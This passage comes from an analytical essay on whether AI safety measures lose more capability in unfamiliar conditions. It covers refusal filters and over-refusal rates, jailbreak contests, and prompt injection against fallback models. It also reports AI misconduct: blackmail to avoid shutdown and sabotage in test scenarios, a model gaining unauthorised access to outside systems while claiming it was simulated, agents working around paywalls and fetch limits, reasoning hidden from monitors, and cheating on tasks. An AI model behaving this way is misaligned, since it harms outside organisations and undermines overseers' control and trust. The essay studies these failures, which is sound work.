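| 4 | 4.7% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 75% |

Unfamiliar requests could steepen the tradeoff between missed harm and over-refusal by making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. For example, a filter may have learned that questions about malicious code usually come from attackers, and then receive one from an engineer who is cleaning up after an attack. If the distance between the two groups falls from 5 to 2, the filter must refuse 63% of harmless requests to keep missed harm at 1%. Cutting missed harm from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.4 percentage points of over-refusal at a distance of 5 and 23 points at a distance of 2.

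If developers don't notice the change, they may leave the threshold where it was. The result then depends on which group moved. The last column of the table assumes that harmful requests have come to look more harmless, so safety falls and over-refusal stays at 0.4%. If harmless requests have come to look more harmful, safety is unchanged and over-refusal rises to 4.7% or 63%. If each group moves one standard deviation towards the other, the filter refuses 4.7% of harmless requests and misses 9% of harmful ones.

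Higher stakes also justify more refusals, even if the requests stay the same. A developer who weighs the harm H of a missed request against the loss B from a wrong refusal should set the threshold at

t = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − q)B / (qH)],

where q is the share of requests that are harmful. If a more capable model makes each missed request ten times as harmful, the best threshold falls by 2.3/d. Starting from 1% missed harm, over-refusal would rise from 0.4% to 1.3% at a distance of 5, and from 4.7% to 14% at a distance of 4.

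An average over all users can hide most of this. If 1% of harmless requests come from a profession for which the distance is 2, and the distance is 5 for everyone else, the filter refuses 63% of that profession's harmless requests but only 1% of harmless requests overall.

### Tests with borderline requests

XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) were the first widely used tests of over-refusal. They contain harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, meaning that the models rarely refused the harmless requests in them. Models may have become generally better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or developers may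 have trained them on similar questions. The result applies only to the models' own refusals, because the experiment recorded blocks by the developers' filters separately.

Models still refuse harmless requests in less familiar formats such as audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-capable models on harmless requests that seem harmful. Every model refused some of them, with average refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. These models are not the latest, and without results for the same requests in writing, it is unclear how much of the over-refusal was due to the audio.

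When the testers added a written description of the background, over-refusal fell in every model. Context can move the bell curve for harmless requests away from the one for harmful requests. Better information could therefore have prevented part of the loss, although a malicious user could also invent a reassuring background.

A model can also have a low rate of over-refusal because its threshold for refusing is more permissive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. In its tests, Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

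The closest evidence on languages other than English comes from Yoon and colleagues, who found that users of most of these languages lost more helpfulness and got less protection. The detection model predicts this result when both groups of requests move towards a fixed threshold, but the finding is about helpfulness, not refusal rates.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of filters on ordinary traffic. It trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on examples produced from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed.

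*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured over-refusal on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could easily be 50% lower or higher. The filter also added an estimated 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, assuming an efficient implementation.

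Anthropic ran automated tests with attacks held out of the filter's training, including unfamiliar strategies, and the filter made the model substantially more resistant to them. Anthropic therefore tested safety under a distribution shift, but measured over-refusal in normal conditions. A random sample of chats contains few requests from people who study toxins or viruses professionally, so they can learn little from the 0.38-point figure about how often the filter would block their work.

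The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems:

- the earlier design, with one classifier for requests and another for answers;
- a single classifier that examines the request and answer together;
- a cascade, in which a first classifier screens the traffic and a second examines what the first finds suspicious;
- a production version of the cascade, whose first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity.

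The researchers counted the high-risk weaknesses that people found per thousand attempts to break each system. The production version was the most resistant and needed the least computation. Its refusal rate was 0.05% in the first week after Anthropic deployed it.

The two refusal figures are hard to compare because 0.38 points is an increase measured on a fixed sample of conversations, while 0.05% is the refusal rate on live traffic, where some refusals may have been correct. But the improvement in both resistance and computation shows that the earlier system was below the tradeoff curve.

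The compute a cascade uses depends on the requests it receives, because the second stage examines only those the first stage passes on. Suppose the first stage adds 1% to the compute needed to run the model, and the second adds 24% for each request it examines. If the first stage passes on 5% of requests, the total overhead is 2.2%. If unfamiliar requests make it pass on half, the overhead is 13%, even if the second stage then clears every one of them.

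### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names on 9 November. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. Because the model is the same, any real difference in their scores is due to the safeguards.

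In June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began sending requests flagged by Fable's classifiers to an older, weaker model. This fallback reduces capability less than an outright refusal would. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. Some of those fallbacks were for harmful requests that the classifiers correctly flagged.

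By contrast, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Beneficial and harmful work can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also left a safety margin, so the classifier blocked many requests that were very likely harmless. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

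Security workers had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to the weaker model, according to a copy of the article on longform.social. These were one expert's first trials, so they don't show how often work is wrongly blocked.

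In August, Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, mainly for everyday health questions and education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In the detection model, an 85% cut in over-refusal could come from a better classifier or a higher threshold. With an initial distance of 2 between the groups, the cut would reduce over-refusal from 63% to 9%. A better classifier could achieve this by increasing the distance to 3.6, with missed harm still at 1%. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also achieve it, but missed harm would rise to 25%. Anthropic wrote that the retrained classifier could distinguish more subtle differences and still generally caught harmful and dual-use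 requests. This supports the first explanation, but Anthropic gave no rate of missed harm.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction came from the company's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which didn't require a more accurate classifier. The safeguards still redirected penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Without the original rates, neither percentage shows how much harmless work the filters still block.

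### How much capability the fallback takes away

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a footnote quoted by the blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). The test's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance, and paddo concludes that the safeguards blocked work unrelated to hacking.

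Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is less certain than paddo suggests. If the gap is accurate, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5% of the tasks, and probably more, since the weaker model would have solved some of the tasks it received.

The November release shows a smaller gap on a different test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks. The 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error. The page gives scores only for Mythos 5.2 on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. Fable's users should expect to lose the most capability in those fields.

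We can roughly estimate that loss for biology, where flagged requests go to an older model, Opus 5. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench-Science.

| Model | Score | Lead over Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.0% | – |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | −4.3 points |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 23.6 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | 45.6 points |

When Opus 5 answered a request meant for Fable 5, this test measured no loss for the user. With Fable 5.2, the user loses about 46 points from the same fallback. If Fable 5.2 sent 5% of a typical user's tasks to Opus 5, that user would lose about 2 points on average, while a biologist whose tasks all went to Opus 5 would lose about 46. These figures are only a guide because the test covers more sciences than biology. But they show that a safety measure can take away more capability even when the requests stay the same, because the main model improves and the fallback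 doesn't.

Developers may also choose stricter thresholds when a model is more capable, as the formula for the best threshold implies. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. These classifiers caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

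### When attackers change the conditions

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external contest that offered rewards for breaking its safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method of bypassing the safeguards on many kinds of request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. After the launch, an attack became known that led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned, a new classifier blocked that attack in over 99% of cases. This figure is only weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new attack.

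Users then complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmark group found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. The safety failure came first, and users noticed a loss of capability after the fix. The order was similar at Waymo, whose cars drove into floodwater before the company withdrew them from flooded areas.

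Developers can make such attacks harder by hiding a filter, but users then can't tell when it has affected their work. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards against requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be more robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

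The detection model assumes that a flagged request can do no more harm. A fallback can break that assumption, because the weaker model may be easier to manipulate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Paddo reports these results from the system card:

- In one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself.
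- Against a stronger attacker, the classifiers passed on 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a fallback model, and none was among Fable's own 2,826 answers.
- In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

The classifiers send the most suspicious-looking requests to the fallback models, so those models may have faced harder attacks. Comparing the whole systems avoids this problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. On those requests, the filter reduced both capability and safety. Simply refusing them would have prevented the harm but left harmless users without an answer.

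### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's verification programmes for security teams and life scientists can supply information that the filter lacks. The wording of a question about a virus may not show whether the person asking works on vaccines or weapons, but checking that person's employer might. Like the written background in AOR-Bench, this information can distinguish requests that look the same, so Anthropic can loosen the safeguards for verified professionals without loosening them for everyone.

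The loss then falls on harmless users without approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic planned to expand access and had expanded both programmes by November. A hospital laboratory that first needs help with an unfamiliar pathogen during an outbreak would have to apply and wait, or use the weaker model.

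## Language-model agents in situations their safety training did not cover

A language-model agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next one, sometimes for many hours without anyone checking. Filtering requests gives limited protection, because an agent given a harmless task can still do harm while completing it. In this section, capability means how well an agent completes its tasks, and safety means how rarely it takes harmful or unauthorised actions.

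Using tools can itself be a distribution shift, because developers built much of their safety training around chat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to avoid harm almost entirely with chats that did not involve tools. This training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

### Training on the test and training on something else

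Kutasov and colleagues studied a test that places a model in a fictional workplace and gives it a strong goal, tools and an unethical way to reach the goal. In one scenario, the model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

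The researchers blame gaps in safety training. They argue that when this training doesn't cover a situation, a model follows patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes many stories about AI systems that harm people. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They then trained the model on different sets of examples.

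| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas; answers avoid the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas; answers also give ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The first set helped little, although its cases closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues produced the second set by giving Claude extra instructions about honesty and human control while it wrote the answers, then deleting the instructions before training. These answers more often explained why the harmful option was wrong.

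In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without using tools. Training on this set matched the best result with 1/28 of the data. Most of the effect came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. (The constitution behind the company's filters is a different document.) Without that step, the model took the harmful option 19% of the time.

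Training on cases like the test lowered the test's misbehaviour rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Of the versions compared, the one trained on the advice set had the best overall audit result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar gap. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to which Anthropic applied the newer methods.

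Training on the test also makes the test less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five is broadly unsafe, and a test catches 90% of unsafe models and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. If training on similar cases teaches unsafe models to pass, so that the test catches only 10% of them, that chance rises to 18%. This is almost the same as the 20% chance before testing, even though the scores would look better than before.

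Another approach trains a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's experiments with documents about alignment found no difference on tests of autonomous work. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. The examples used in safety training therefore don't fully determine how a model will behave in other situations.

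Kutasov and colleagues found that safety can weaken or carry over when conditions change, depending on the training. They measured misbehaviour rather than capability, so their results are not evidence about whether safety then reduces capability more. The small size of the advice set suggests only that the development tax, meaning the resources spent on the alignment work itself, can be low. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers warn that the methods may work less well on more capable ones.

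### Training on beneficial traits

The strongest evidence that safety can carry over to new situations with little loss of capability comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and planning for what could go wrong, across 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, in time for a visit. In a good answer, the model looks for a way to avoid changing the robots' software, or else updates only a few robots that are charging and prepares to reverse the change.

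The researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. They trained one on ordinary data throughout, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. They compared the models on 53 independently built tests of deception, cheating, safety, health advice and similar matters. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

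Two further experiments tested whether the training had only covered the same subjects as the tests. A model whose trait conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, a large gain but still a low score. A model whose trait conversations excluded health and science improved on tests of health advice.

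The improvement came from what the training rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues found significant improvement on seven of the ten representative tests when they rewarded the traits, but on none when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness.

Capability didn't fall on any of the tests they report.

| Test | Ordinary training | With trait training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
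| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 points |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 points |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 points |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, but the other two could be due to chance. By these measures the alignment tax was zero or negative, even though the trait data had displaced ordinary training data. The software engineering gain might have come from the model cheating less and solving more problems properly, but the experiment doesn't test this. The error bars for the safety tests reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

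The trait-trained model refused more requests. The share it refused rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Both are increases of about 80%, but they amount to 1.2 percentage points in conversations and 10.7 in the tests. If the same fraction of the extra refusals were mistakes in both settings, the loss of help would be about nine times larger in the tests. That probably overstates the loss in the tests, because many of them deliberately probe unsafe behaviour and a model ought to refuse many of the requests. Refusals don't explain the improved safety scores, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests where both models answered.

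The transfer was also smaller on more realistic tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real traffic, and the trait-trained model improved on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points. Its average improvement on the other 37 must therefore have been about 11.5 points. The realistic tests may have left less room for improvement, or the models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to the benefit in ordinary use.

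Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the models with a hidden instruction to give poor medical advice. Across five health tests, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 (64%), while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336 (26%). Both models improved by about the same amount when the instruction encouraged careful advice instead, so the trait training had not made the model ignore instructions in general. The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's behaviour outside medicine deteriorated much less than the comparison model's, but the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference.

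This is strong evidence that safety need not weaken as soon as a task looks new. It is weaker evidence about whether safety reduces capability, because the researchers measured safety in many unfamiliar settings but capability mostly on standard benchmarks. A direct test would give both models long, unfamiliar jobs with tools and count how many each completed without causing harm.

A smaller study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, supports the same conclusion. AI agents designed training methods for ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The best methods reduced the problems on a held-out benchmark and in longer audit conversations, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and largely preserved general capability. But researchers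 could already describe and measure these problems, and an agent in a new setting may fail in a way that no benchmark covers.

### How often alignment training carries over

Researchers at Anthropic have become less optimistic about how broadly the company's training works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and its recent work includes investigating serious misbehaviour, so it may see failures more often than successes.

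Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that worked only in situations similar to its examples. They had to try many datasets before finding one that carried over well, and a developer can recognise such a dataset only by testing in situations the training did not cover. Lindsey's remark is about how far safety extends, not how much it reduces capability.

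Poor generalisation matters more if nobody can detect it. Developers now rely partly on monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity could help, and Lindsey's team has made developing them a priority.

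### Cybersecurity exercises connected to the real internet

Failures during Anthropic's own testing provide examples of situations that safety training did not cover. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

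In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model still usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because it also accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

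Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30% of the time.

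A behaviour can therefore be common in one situation but very rare overall. Suppose that situation arises in one in 100,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in 80% of those. A developer who checked 10,000 typical runs would have a 92% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Ten test runs that recreated the situation would almost certainly reveal it, but someone would first have to think of testing that situation.

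Even a faithful copy of a real system may not show how models would act in the original, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the copy. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. The assessment is evidence of safety failing when conditions change, and the lower rates of harmful actions in newer models suggest that training can reduce these failures. It doesn't compare the capability of safer and less safe agents.

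### Unintended actions on real websites

The next cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
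- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

Most of the cases show what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, notes that the detailed examples arose in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks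 every day, so the company also relies on alignment training and classifiers.

An agent that tries another route when a page fails to load completes more tasks than one that gives up, but this persistence becomes harmful when the obstacle is a payment page or an access control. A safety rule that stopped the agent at every obstacle would take away much more capability than one that stopped it only at deliberate restrictions. The narrower rule requires the agent to distinguish deliberate restrictions from other obstacles, which could be harder on unfamiliar websites. Safety could plausibly take away more capability when conditions change for this reason, but Anthropic's cases don't measure whether it does.

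Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Before October, the company could run evaluations that let a model use the live web. Safety restricted them only after the failure, as it did when Waymo withdrew its robotaxis from flooded roads.

Cutting an agent's internet connection limits it more on some tasks than on others. The cybersecurity exercises were supposed to run offline, so cutting the connection properly would have been a slack constraint that took nothing away from them. A test of how well an agent collects data from live websites cannot run without a connection. Anthropic could use saved copies of the websites instead, but it would then learn less about how its models behave on live ones, where they had just failed.

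The suspension was a broad emergency measure, and clearer instructions or better monitoring might provide similar safety with a smaller loss, so it isn't evidence that the tradeoff curve got worse. It also affected Anthropic's evaluations, not customers' use of Claude, and Anthropic gave no figure for the work it delayed.

After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. In Leike's terms, this is a time-to-deployment tax. Benchmark comparisons of a model before and after safety training would miss this delay, because the finished model may score just as well when it arrives.

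### Judging safety from present tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour is low. It adds that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

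Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were adequate. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

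The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

The reason for the low estimate matters because capability changes quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of serious hidden misalignment, a misaligned model has a 5% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail to stop it half the time. The overall risk is 0.25%. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 80%, the risk becomes 4%, with no change in alignment or safeguards. We could infer little about the successor from the earlier model's safety, which depended mostly on weak capability.

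That change may already be under way. After receiving extensive access to private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research by then.

Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests, so better scores would not necessarily be reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues produced a small version of this problem when they trained on cases like those in their own test.

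METR's reviews concern safety and do not estimate how much capability is lost in achieving it. But if the July models posed little risk mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the requirement to avoid one barely constrained them. The small benchmark losses from today's safety training would then reflect a requirement that is still easy to meet. Nobody has yet measured how much capability would be lost in meeting it with a model that could cause a catastrophe.

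## Whether benchmark costs predict costs in new conditions

Benchmarks usually give the cost of a safety measure as an average over all test cases, so a large loss in rare conditions hardly changes the result. Suppose a safety measure lowers capability by 1% in normal conditions and by 60% in a crisis, and crises make up 0.5% of cases. The average loss is

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 60% ≈ 1.3%.

A developer who tested only normal conditions would report a 1% loss, and including crises in their true proportion would add only 0.3 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, chance would typically move the measured loss by about 0.4 points, so the effect of the crises would be hard to distinguish from chance.

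If each crisis case matters 100 times as much as a normal one, the weighted loss is

(0.995 × 1% + 0.5 × 60%) / (0.995 + 0.5) ≈ 21%.

The safety measure is the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ. A hospital and a games studio could reasonably choose different weights, but neither can apply them to a benchmark that reports only a single average.

### The rule of three

Developers sometimes report that a system never failed in testing. If it had no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule works because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for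 samples larger than 30. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm.

If a system gets through 3,000 randomly chosen trials without failing, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if 0.5% of those trials were crises, it faced only 15 of them, and its failure rate in a crisis could be almost 20%. If the testers left crises out, the trials set no upper limit on that rate. To show that the crisis failure rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 crisis trials without a failure, so they would have to draw about 600,000 random cases or create crises on purpose.

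The trials must also be independent. Three thousand taxi trips on one sunny afternoon all share the same weather, so they provide only one sample of it.

### When normal accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Developers could skip most crisis tests if performance in normal conditions reliably predicted performance in other conditions. The best evidence that it can do so comes from image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Among models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test photographs almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected set (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was nearly as good for photographs of objects in unusual scenes (0.95).

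In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They found a similar relation for satellite images from later years (0.98) and a looser one for wildlife photographs from new cameras (0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet).

These relations are straight lines only after a rescaling called the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

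Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(normal accuracy) + b.

The gap between two models can change greatly even when both lie exactly on such a line. The table uses invented figures, with a = 1 and a more negative b for a larger shift.

| Shift | Ordinary model | Safer model | Accuracy lost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| Mild (b = −0.5) | 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 points |
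| Severe (b = −2) | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points |
| Extreme (b = −4) | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points |

The loss more than quadruples, then nearly disappears because neither model gets much right. Normal accuracy predicts the loss perfectly here, but only after tests under shift have established the line.

A safety measure can also move a model off the line. Taori and colleagues call the distance above it effective robustness:

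ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(normal accuracy of f),

where β is the line's prediction. If the original model lies on the line, then

safety cost under shift = loss predicted by the line − ρ.

Adversarially trained classifiers, which lose clean accuracy in exchange for resistance to attack, scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on two collections of videos. A classifier got credit only if it correctly labelled every frame in a short sequence of nearly identical frames.

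The adversarially trained networks were still less accurate than the same networks without that training, by 8.5 and 0.7 points among models with the ResNet-50 architecture. If both sets of averages apply to the same models, these losses were smaller than the roughly 15 and 6 points the line predicted. The averages don't show whether the losses were larger or smaller than on single frames. Neighbouring frames also differ by small changes, much like those used in adversarial training. Taori and colleagues found that most robustness methods gave no such advantage on other natural shifts.

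Safety on a benchmark can also predict safety in new conditions. Croce and colleagues found that classifiers with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on altered versions of the dataset.

### When the prediction fails

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. When detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new one.

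Using the same tissue samples, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on different features in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Over part of the range, classifiers with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. Inverse relations also appeared to some extent in four of five other datasets. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed them because they compared models that were too similar, and pooled training runs or looked only at the end of each run.

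An inverse relation can arise when a feature is useful in one setting and misleading in another. Suppose a classifier can identify animals by shape, which is right 90% of the time everywhere, or by background, which is right 95% of the time in the training photographs but 20% of the time elsewhere. A safety measure that stops it from using the background lowers accuracy by 5 points in normal conditions but raises it by 70 points in the new ones, so predicting from the benchmark would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

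*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data have lower accuracy when conditions change.

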